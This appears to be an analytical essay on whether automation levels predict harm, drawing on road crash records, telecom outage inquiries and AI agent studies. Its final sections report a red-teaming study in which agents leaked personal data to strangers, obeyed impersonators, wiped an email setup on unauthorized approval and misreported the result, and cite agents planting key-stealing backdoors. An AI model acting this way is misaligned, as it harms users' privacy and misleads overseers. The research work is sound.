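In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate about whether levels of automation are worth keeping. The human factors engineer David Kaber wrote an article about the assumptions behind frameworks that classify automation by type and level, and other researchers replied.

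Some replies were harsh. Canellas and Haga report that Sheridan called the US driving categories a key example of levels that don't suit their context. John Lee objected that assigning tasks to automation not only removes them from people but will also "create new functions for the people who are left to manage the automation". Jamieson and Skraaning gave their reply a subtitle about why researchers might consider "throwing the baby out with the bathwater".

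A good argument for keeping an ordered scale is that it lets researchers make predictions they can test. Onnasch and colleagues could combine experiments because they had a way to rank the automation in each, and Jamieson and Skraaning could then test and dispute the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues predicted. Advice to design for teamwork between people and machines may well be wiser, but it is much harder to prove wrong.

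Simplicity also affects whether people use a scheme. Zheng and colleagues wanted one that lawyers, risk staff and engineers could all apply, and they warn that reviewers may ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. They therefore settled for two scales of five levels each, though they reject a single scale. They don't yet have evidence that different reviewers assign the same levels, but they plan to study this.

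Neither argument shows that the scale has to measure autonomy. A company could keep five levels and base them on the largest loss an agent could cause before someone stopped it. Reviewers would find this scale just as simple, and researchers could test it against actual losses. The payment agent would rank near the top with or without a reviewer, and would move down when the company capped its payments.

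## What road crash records show about level and harm

Of the three fields, driving is probably the easiest one for testing whether autonomy levels track harm. Police have recorded crashes for decades, and since 2021 US companies have had to report many crashes that involve automation. The ideal evidence would be crash rates per mile for every level on the same kinds of road, but researchers don't have these rates, mainly because most companies don't publish their mileage. Instead, they have compared Level 2 crashes with Level 4 crashes, cars that have Level 2 features with cars that lack them, and Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers.

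### How serious a crash must be to enter the record

Most of the US data comes from the Standing General Order, under which named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes to NHTSA if automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems (ADS), and companies have always had to report a larger share of their ADS crashes than of their Level 2 crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the reporting thresholds for both groups, effective June 16, 2025.

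| Worst result of the crash | Level 2, before | Level 2, now | ADS, before | ADS, now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment or an air bag deployment | Report | Report | Report | Report |
| A collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report | Report | Report | Report |
| A tow-away | Report | No report | Report | Report |
| Damage over $1,000 | No report | No report | Report | Report |
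| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | No report | Report | Report in some cases, such as when no other vehicle was involved |

Under the old ADS rule, any injury or property damage made a crash reportable, according to the law firm Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). The Department of Transportation notes that tow-aways then counted for both ADS and Level 2 vehicles. Suppose a car ends up in a ditch and needs a tow, but no air bag goes off and nobody goes to hospital. If a Level 2 feature was on, the crash was reportable until June 2025 but no longer is, while the same crash in a robotaxi is still reportable. A fall in Level 2 reports after that date could therefore come entirely from the new rule.

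Reporting thresholds also distort comparisons of severity. Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 crashes, of which 50 cause an injury and 2 of those 50 are fatal. One fleet's owner must report every crash, so 0.2% of its reported crashes are fatal. The other must report only injury crashes, so its fatal share is 4%. Although the fleets have the same number of crashes and deaths, the second appears to crash one-twentieth as often, with each crash 20 times as likely to be fatal.

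Companies also differ in how much they know about their crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that ADS vehicles usually have good sensors and data links, while most Level 2 cars belong to private owners. If an owner doesn't report a crash, or doesn't say the feature was on, the manufacturer may never find out. A carmaker with better data links can therefore report more crashes because it knows about more of them. NHTSA warns against treating the reports as representative of all crashes. It also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate.

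Crashes are difficult to count because one crash can produce several reports. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records of Level 4 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the description of a crash, the software version, and whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions.

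### Level 2 crashes against Level 4 crashes

*Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2024) uses Level 2 crashes from NHTSA's records and Level 4 crashes from reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department required companies to report damage of any amount.

| | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
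| Crashes | 1,001 | 548 |
| On a highway | 67% | 2% |
| At an intersection or on a local street | 32% | 94% |
| At 20 mph or less | 13% | 80% |
| No injury | 89% | 66% |
| Minor injury | 5% | 26% |
| Moderate injury or worse, including death | 6% | 8% |

Level 4 looks worse than Level 2 on these figures, because 34% of its crashes caused an injury, compared with 11% at Level 2. This is surprising, since low speeds and a low reporting threshold should both have made the injury share at Level 4 smaller.

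The Level 2 figures are probably incomplete. A Level 2 crash qualified for NHTSA's records only if it led to a death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment or a tow, or involved someone such as a pedestrian or motorcyclist. In the dataset, 8% of Level 2 crashes involved an air bag, 8% a tow, 3% a pedestrian or motorcycle and 11% an injury. Even with no overlap, these add up to only 30% of the crashes. Air bags and tows in the other vehicle may explain some of the rest, but many reports probably lacked the information.

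A team at Morgan State University found the opposite in *Machine Learning Assessment of Crash Severity in ADS and ADAS-L2 Involved Crashes* (2025). Using NHTSA's records from July 2021 to the end of 2024, they counted 2,193 Level 2 crashes, of which 2.19% were fatal, and 1,434 ADS crashes, of which 0.12% were fatal. They also found a higher share of injuries at Level 2, and suggested drivers may react late when they have to take over.

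That explanation is plausible, but the data doesn't support it over simpler ones. The fatal share was about 18 times as high at Level 2, but in the invented example above, a difference in thresholds alone produced a 20-fold gap between equally dangerous fleets. Level 2 crashes also tend to happen on faster roads.

The severity of 82% of the Level 2 crashes was unknown. About 48 were fatal, which is 2% of all the Level 2 crashes but 12% of the roughly 390 whose severity is known. The true share is probably closer to 2%, since a manufacturer is more likely to hear about a death than a minor injury. The ADS count of 1,434 probably includes duplicates, since Teoh and colleagues found only 977 separate Level 4 incidents over the same period. They also found no fatal Level 4 crashes. NHTSA says companies sometimes labeled Level 2 systems as ADS, which may be one reason for the difference.

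Ding and colleagues found that different factors predicted injury in Level 2 and Level 4 crashes, and their tests rejected a single statistical model of injuries at both levels with more than 99% confidence. But all the Level 2 crashes in their data came from one database and all the Level 4 crashes from another, so the tests can't separate the effect of the level from that of the database.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a study by NHTSA staff, covers 1,493 separate ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In about 60% of those with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still. Rear-end crashes were the most common type among cars and other light vehicles, at 31%, and in 97% of them another vehicle hit the automated one.

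A stopped car can share the blame for a crash, because it may have braked without good reason or stopped in a bad place. But in most of these crashes, the automated car did not drive into something. Many would not appear in Level 2 records, because nobody went to hospital and no air bag went off.

The crashes also depend on the job the vehicle was doing. Among sideswipes in which another vehicle struck a car with no safety driver, 24% happened while the car was picking up a passenger, compared with none of those in which the car had a safety driver. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, quotes a report of a rider who opened a door into the path of a passing SUV. A taxi service carries this risk whether a person or a computer is driving. Espeland says the figures are descriptive and are not claims about safety.

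The mix of crash types varies even within the ADS group. Rear-end crashes make up 57% of the crashes with a safety driver and the system engaged, but 25% of those without a safety driver. Some of this difference may come from when and where companies used safety drivers.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, tried to make fairer comparisons by matching crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven cars. They estimated that the odds of an ADS crash were about a third as high as those of a human-driven crash in rain, but twice as high in turns and more than five times as high at dawn or dusk.

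These odds could partly reflect when the vehicles drive. Suppose robotaxis do 20% of their driving at dawn or dusk and human drivers do 5%. Even if both crash equally often per mile, crashes at those hours will make up four times as large a share of the robotaxis' total. Ruling this out would require mileage for each condition, which the study doesn't have.

In *Driving with Influence*, Astle and Haus (2026) also found that collision types and the vehicles' movements before the crash clearly distinguish Level 2 crashes from ADS crashes. They note that companies have largely confined the two kinds of system to different roads, so their crashes would be expected to differ. None of these studies shows which level is safer per mile.

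### Whether Level 2 prevents crashes

Comparing similar cars with and without a Level 2 feature avoids several of these problems. Police report crashes the same way for both groups, and researchers can estimate how far the cars drove.

Crash rates still depend heavily on road type. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, which makes their crash rate per mile about a third of that on other roads. A feature that people use only on interstates could therefore look three times as safe as manual driving elsewhere without preventing any crashes. Cicchino cites a study by Goodall that adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for freeway driving. After the adjustment, the rates with and without Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, were closer than the company had reported.

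Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The study covered police-reported crashes in 17 states and compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs with different equipment. It counted only the kinds of crash that Level 2 might prevent, and looked separately at interstates and similar roads. A summary from IIHS (2024) gives these figures for the Rogue:

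| Equipment | Front-to-rear crash rate, compared with no crash avoidance features |
| --- | --- |
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system | 62% lower |

Cars with Level 2 had about a quarter fewer of these crashes than cars without it (a 62% reduction versus 49%). Cicchino found the same difference on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have the system on, so something else about the cars or their drivers must explain at least part of it. Headlights may be one factor, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the differences were greatest in the dark.

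For BMWs, Cicchino studied only lane departure crashes, because the cars with Level 2 also had better emergency braking. Level 2 made no significant difference. IIHS's sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), had earlier studied insurance claims for the same cars. Claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower for BMWs with collision warning and emergency braking, and 25% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control. Adding Level 2 did not significantly reduce claims further.

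The check on slow roads makes the IIHS study more convincing than a simple comparison of equipment. The study's main weakness is that nobody knew whether the feature was on when a car crashed. If drivers used a Level 2 feature for 10% of their miles and it halved their crash rate while it was on, the car's overall crash rate would fall by only 5%, assuming those miles were otherwise as risky as the rest. Researchers could easily miss a change that small, and they could just as easily miss a feature that made driving moderately more dangerous. The cars were also 5 to 11 years old when IIHS published the results, and newer systems may do better.

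A much larger study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), covers cars up to model year 2023. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA that the nonprofit MITRE operates, combined equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It estimated that automatic emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by 49%, almost exactly the IIHS figure for the Rogue.

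For Level 2 the most relevant part is lane centering, which steers continuously. Lane keeping assistance only nudges a car that is drifting out of its lane. PARTS looked at crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. It compared cars that had lane keeping but not lane centering, and separately cars that had both, with cars that had no lane assistance at all:

| | Lane keeping only | Lane keeping and lane centering |
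| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer crashes of all kinds | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) |
| Fewer crashes with moderate or worse injury | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that lane centering adds any benefit. Only the more advanced combination significantly reduced fatal and serious crashes, by 12% (about 1% to 21%), which is why PARTS describes its benefit as the most consistent. But a significant result for one group and not for another doesn't mean that the groups differ. PARTS also had data only on factory-installed equipment, and lane centering isn't always part of a Level 2 system.

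A study by General Motors and the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) covers GM cars from model years 2020 to 2024. According to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026), injury crashes fell by 14% to 57% depending on the feature, with lane keeping assistance at the low end and automatic emergency braking at the high end. Neither feature counts towards a car's SAE level, so the figures support emergency features but don't show that Level 2 helps. An earlier study of GM's Super Cruise, which Cicchino cites, found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without the system.

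The evidence on Level 2 is consistent with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more fatal US crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on, and question how much the public can learn from heavily redacted federal records. These crashes deserve investigation, but without mileage on comparable roads they can't show whether the systems cause more deaths than they prevent. A driver who wants fewer crashes has much better reason to buy automatic emergency braking, which leaves the car at Level 0, than a Level 2 system.

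### Waymo against human drivers

The best evidence that a high level of autonomy can be safer comes from Waymo, which runs driverless Level 4 taxis and publishes their mileage. Teoh and colleagues compared these taxis with human drivers in the same urban areas and years, in a study funded by IIHS.

The researchers first had to account for different reporting thresholds, because Waymo had to report almost any contact, while people leave more than half of US crashes unreported to the police. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the taxi's sensors and the company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases together, counting a "maybe" as a yes.

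Waymo's driverless taxis had 372 crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. The police-reported rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so a direct comparison would have made Waymo look almost twice as dangerous, but only 64 of the 372 crashes passed the test.

| Crashes per million miles, excluding interstates and freeways | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
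| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Ran into the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle ran into it from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Involved a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |

The last two rows are uncertain. Only three crashes involved cyclists, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times as high. The interval for being hit from behind barely includes no difference from the human rate.

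Waymo's advantage over human drivers would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded, or 45%. That would bring Waymo's total to about 203 police-reportable crashes, which would match the human rate. Errors on that scale are unlikely because, according to the records, police were involved in only 16% of the crashes that the researchers coded as not reportable.

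The mix of cities doesn't explain the result either. If human drivers had divided their miles between the four cities as Waymo did, Waymo's rate would still have been about 67% lower than theirs.

Other limits are harder to remove:

- *Roads.* Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human ones. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets, but nobody has mileage by speed limit. The human figures also cover whole urban regions, while Waymo served only parts of them.
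- *Empty taxis.* In 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was in the Waymo. This lowers its injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt, even if the crash is just as hard.
- *The human average.* Human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted. A taxi can beat this average and still do worse than an alert, careful driver.
- *Deaths.* Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study. At the human rate about 1.1 would be expected over 50 million miles, so an equally deadly fleet would have had roughly a one in three chance of having none.

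Some of the cars people were driving had no automatic emergency braking, which cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half. Even if fitting it to every car halved the human rate of running into the vehicle in front, from 0.43 to about 0.22, Waymo's rate would still be roughly 80% lower. Modern braking alone therefore probably doesn't explain Waymo's advantage in these crashes, although Waymo's rate is based on just two of them.

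This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis crashed less often than human drivers did in these places. Teoh and colleagues say earlier studies using other methods also found lower crash rates, by 55% to 64%. They also say the results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo expands later.

### Differences within Level 4

The same company, with the same level of automation, had different results in different cities:

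| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin data show very little, because two crashes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo's smaller advantage in San Francisco may mean that dense city traffic is harder for it, but the comparison is also less fair there, because Waymo drove mostly in the city itself while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. In Phoenix the bias could instead favor Waymo, because Arizona police record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

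Comparing companies is even harder. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless Level 4 cars until October 2023. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of its reported crashes serious enough to involve the police, against 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's cars were also slightly more likely to have been the main contributor to such crashes while driverless (22% against 16%). But these figures are shares of crashes, not rates, and a company that avoids minor crashes will have a higher share of serious ones even if it has no more of them per mile. Cruise also did most of its driverless driving in San Francisco, and Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data to calculate its crash rate.

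Single crashes have affected Level 4 companies more than their average crash rates have. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person and probably made the injuries worse. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down Level 4 programs, though they may not be typical. The crash records also depend partly on companies' honesty. NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise over its failure to report the 2023 crash fully.

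Tesla's robotaxis are newer. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the company began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the vehicles met federal safety standards. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, writes that Tesla had reported four more ADS crashes earlier in the year, including one classified as a collision involving a remote operator. Without the matching mileage, these four crashes can't show whether Tesla does better or worse than Waymo.

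The level also depends on whether a remote operator steers the car or only advises it, but Teoh and colleagues found that NHTSA's data doesn't distinguish between the two. Some crashes in the Level 4 records may therefore have happened while a person was driving remotely.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Texas involving another operator, Avride, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. NHTSA's concerns included cars that changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for them. In August 2026 Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. The company said that incidents per mile had fallen steadily. That may be true, but these crashes sound very different from the typical ADS crash, in which someone hits a stationary car.

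Crash rates also miss dangerous behavior that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because reports of robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses had continued after a software fix (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. A company with an excellent average crash rate can still handle one situation badly, and even a rare mistake could be terrible when a child is crossing in front of a school bus.

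Crash records can also miss harm caused by delays to emergency services. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that self-driving companies had to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by two minutes, a patient might die, but the company would have no crash to report.

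### Almost nothing on Level 3

Risk might be most likely to peak at Level 3, because the driver can stop watching but must take over when asked. The records can't test this. Of the 1,493 ADS crashes that Wiacek counted, only four involved Level 3 vehicles, and all four were prototypes. Without mileage data, four crashes could mean either that Level 3 is very safe or that hardly anyone was using it. NHTSA groups Levels 3 to 5 together as "ADS", which hides the lack of Level 3 data, since findings about ADS are in practice findings about Level 4.

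### The driving levels on the four tests

The driving levels don't clearly pass any of the four tests. They come closest on *agreement*, because people are unlikely to confuse a driverless taxi with a car on cruise control. But companies have sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2, and Uber's test vehicle counted as Level 4 in 2018 even though it had a test driver behind the wheel.

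The results so far are consistent with Level 2 changing risk little and Level 4 being much safer. The best guess is probably that risk is lower at Level 4 than at Level 2. But the evidence for Level 4 comes almost entirely from one careful company on city streets, the evidence for Level 2 comes mostly from highways, and there is no evidence for Level 3. Level 4 cars from a less careful company could turn out to be riskier than Level 2 cars.

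Cars at the same level can have very different crash risks. A Level 0 car without automatic emergency braking can run into the vehicle in front twice as often as one with it. Risk may vary just as much among Level 4 cars, but only Waymo has published enough mileage for outsiders to measure its crash rate.

The test of *added information* has a partial answer. Among similar cars, knowing that one has a Level 2 feature adds little information about its crash risk once you know what crash avoidance equipment it has. Nobody has made an equally good comparison between Level 2 and Level 4. One might be possible in Austin, where Tesla could publish mileage and crashes for both its driver assistance and its Cybercabs, on the same streets and with the same reporting threshold.

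Better records would help with all four tests. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to record who or what was driving at the moment of impact and to require monthly mileage for each location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. Separating those miles would matter most, because a Level 4 car can pose different risks with and without a test driver.

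## What network outages and AI agent incidents show

Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company publishes its mileage. No public database of network outages or AI agent incidents appears to record both a system's autonomy level and its exposure, so outsiders can't calculate incident rates by level. The evidence comes from individual cases and a few studies.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, collects reports of large outages. A mobile operator must report an outage of at least 30 minutes if it could affect an emergency call center or if users could lose a total of 900,000 minutes of phone service, for example if 30,000 people lose service for half an hour. But the FCC presumes these reports are confidential, according to its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), so the public hears mainly about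 the outages that the FCC investigates.

Access to the files would help, but the 30-minute reporting threshold would still distort comparisons between autonomy levels. If automation cut a network's repair time from 40 minutes to 20, each fault would do about half as much harm, but the number of reported outages would fall to zero.

The harm from even a major outage can be unclear. After a Verizon outage in January 2026 that lasted at least ten hours, the FCC asked how the outage had affected consumers and public safety agencies (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information*, 2026).

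### Three outages that began with routine work

Inquiries into three major outages give much more detail. Canada's telecom regulator published Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), on a nationwide outage at Rogers. The FCC investigated an outage at AT&T. In Australia, the board of Optus commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former telecom executive. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) quotes the review at length and criticizes it.

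| | Rogers, July 2022 | AT&T, February 2024 | Optus, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a person did | Deleted a filter on some routers | Connected wrongly configured equipment | Isolated a firewall without diverting its traffic |
| What happened automatically | A flood of routing data crashed the core routers | The network disconnected every device to contain the error | Ordinary calls took another route, but emergency calls did not |
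| Reach | Over 12 million customers | Over 125 million devices | About 75% of emergency calls from the affected regions |
| Duration | About 26 hours | At least 12 hours | Almost 14 hours |

In the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core of the network. They did this to tidy up the routers' configuration. The core routers had no overload limit of their own and began to fail within two minutes. Mobile and fixed-line services shared the same core, so both went down.

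The repair took so long partly because Rogers's engineers needed the network to fix it. Their remote access to the routers ran through the failed core, and most of them had only Rogers phones. They had also made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one. Finding the cause took about 14 hours.

AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration of new equipment, but nobody did. Three minutes after an employee connected the equipment, the network shut down voice and 5G data services nationwide. Engineers undid the change in about two hours. Full recovery took at least ten more hours because so many phones tried to reconnect at once that they overwhelmed the systems that register them. The outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to emergency centers.

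Optus's contractor, Nokia, had already upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls without trouble. An engineer who doubted the procedure isolated the sixteenth as a precaution, but nobody diverted its traffic. Alerts went off at both companies. Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade had set off a false alarm, while Optus's engineers asked Nokia about the alerts and investigated no further. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that 605 people tried to call the emergency number and links the failure to two deaths.

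Far fewer people lost service at Optus than at Rogers or AT&T, but its outage may have been among the worst for each person affected. All three outages also involved a problem with emergency calls that has nothing to do with autonomy. A phone can often make an emergency call through a rival network if its own disappears. At Rogers and AT&T, the radio masts stayed on while the systems behind them failed, so many phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't complete the call. Optus's callers had a similar problem, which Schott's review called "most troubling" and possibly an issue for the whole industry, according to Grahame Lynch in *TelSoc News and Events*.

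### Why "low risk" was wrong

Rogers and Optus had both rated the risk of their changes beforehand. Rogers initially rated its upgrade "High". But its risk algorithm took earlier successes into account, and after several phases went well, it rated the change that caused the outage "Low". That change therefore didn't need extra scrutiny, approval from more senior staff or a laboratory test. Optus's paperwork listed its change as having "no impact" and the firewall as "low risk".

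A run of successes is weak evidence about rare failures. If every firewall upgrade had a 10% chance of causing an outage, a run of 15 upgrades would still avoid one about one time in five. The evidence at Rogers was weaker still because the earlier phases involved different changes, and successfully changing one setting is little evidence that deleting a filter is safe. Xona Partners concluded that industry norms call for treating such a change as high risk and testing it in a laboratory, however well the earlier phases went.

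The algorithm also seems to have let past success offset the size of a possible failure. Suppose several successful phases cut the estimated chance of an outage from 1% to 0.2%. If an outage would cut off 12 million customers, the expected number affected is still 24,000. A change with a 5% chance of cutting off 10,000 customers would affect an expected 500. The first change needs more scrutiny even though it is 25 times less likely to cause an outage.

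This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace autonomy levels with direct risk ratings. These ratings at least describe risk itself, but they can be badly wrong, and a mistaken "Low" can lead people to remove the checks that would have revealed the error.

### What a network's level would have predicted

The inquiries attribute the outages to missing reviews, tests and safeguards, and do not rely on autonomy levels to explain them. The level of each process can only be guessed, but the work that went wrong was probably at Level 0 or 1, because people made all three changes and software carries out every change from Level 2 upwards on TM Forum's scale.

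Three outages that investigators chose because they were large can't show whether changes made by hand or by software are safer, though telecom operators could see them as support for automating more. If people make most of the changes, they will also cause most of the outages, even if software is no safer. For example, if an operator makes 9,000 changes by hand and 1,000 by software, and one in 1,000 of each causes an outage, people will cause nine outages and software one.

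Much of what happened next was automatic. Rogers's routers passed on the excess data without human instruction, and no one at AT&T decided to disconnect customers nationwide. An assessor could therefore give the same outage a low autonomy level for the change and a high one for the response, a difference that a network-wide average would hide.

The best evidence for automation comes from the Optus outage, where the same fault hit both ordinary and emergency calls. Ordinary calls rerouted automatically and got through, while emergency calls didn't reroute and mostly failed. The comparison is close to fair because the company, equipment and engineers were the same.

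To fix an earlier problem with one phone model, Optus had cut how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect from 600 seconds to 10. Schott's review found this to be the only significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls. The shorter timer may explain some of the failures.

Better detection would also have helped. Schott found that Optus lacked automated safeguards that should have revealed the failed calls within minutes, according to The Edge Singapore. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so a regional failure was hard to see. If one region makes 10% of a country's emergency calls and three quarters of them fail, the national total of completed calls falls by only 7.5%, which could look like a normal dip in calls.

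After its outage, Rogers automated more of its change process, improved automatic rollback of failed changes, and invested in tools that check router configurations. It also set router limits and began to build a separate core for its mobile network. Xona Partners judged the measures satisfactory. Some of them would raise an autonomy level. The separate core would keep a similar fault from taking down mobile and fixed-line services together, without raising the level.

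AT&T's shutdown complicates the view that higher autonomy means progress. The automatic response cut off every customer, but it was meant to stop the error from spreading to other services, and nobody knows how bad the outage would have been without it. It is clearer that the original mistake was avoidable. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024) says that following known practices would probably have prevented or reduced the outage. These practices include testing a change in a laboratory and having a written plan for undoing it, and all of them had been in place for almost a decade or more.

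### Level 2 agents with access to a command line

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did assign their AI agents an autonomy level. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI model to tools and messaging services. Each ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat server and lasting memory. The agents had unrestricted use of a command line and could rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

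The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a made-up password secret, and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it eventually offered to reset its whole email account. The researcher approved this twice. The agent wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

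Another agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number from an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number, a bank account and medical details. In a third exchange, an agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking, and then the full text of nine. In other failures, agents accepted someone posing as their owner, used up computing resources or passed unsafe practices to one another. The agents did resist some attacks, for example by refusing to help forge an email.

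Shapira and colleagues place these agents at only Level 2 on Mirsky's scale because the agents couldn't reliably recognize when a task was beyond them and hand it back to a person, as Level 3 requires. Mirsky co-wrote the study, so the team is unlikely to have misread the scale.

The low level also fits how the agents behaved. They could act without a prompt through a check-in every 30 minutes and through scheduled tasks, but they rarely used either to pursue a goal. Even when told to work independently, they tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions. Bugs in the scheduling may partly explain this.

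Agents with little autonomy caused serious breaches because they had broad permissions and trusted the wrong people. A company that reviewed only agents at Level 4 and above would have missed all six.

The email reset also shows a weakness in using human approval to grade autonomy. The agent proposed a drastic action, warned that it was drastic and waited for confirmation, as a cautious agent should, but the person who confirmed had no authority over the account. Approval from someone without that authority is not a safeguard and can make an agent look better supervised than it is.

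On Mirsky's scale, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 could even reduce risk, because Level 3 adds the ability to hand over in time. Feng and colleagues' scale, which grades the user's role, would probably place the same agents at a higher level during these incidents, because their owners approved none of the actions. The study could therefore count as evidence of danger at a low level or a high one, depending on the scale.

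The study shows that a low autonomy level doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't show how risk changes with the level. Shapira and colleagues write that they didn't aim to estimate failure rates, because a single counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability. They were trying to cause failures in early-stage software, and they had no comparison group of agents at another level.

### Autonomy and risk in a million agent actions

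Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use on a large scale, which the outage inquiries and *Agents of Chaos* do not. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A high autonomy score means the agent seemed to be operating independently instead of following explicit instructions.

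Anthropic grouped similar actions and averaged the scores. Its published examples include:

| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
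| Checking that a system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The backdoors and the routine system checks have the same autonomy score but very different risk scores. Moving chemicals scores low on autonomy and fairly high on risk. The autonomy score alone would be a poor guide to how much damage these agents could do. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions, including data thefts, were security tests.

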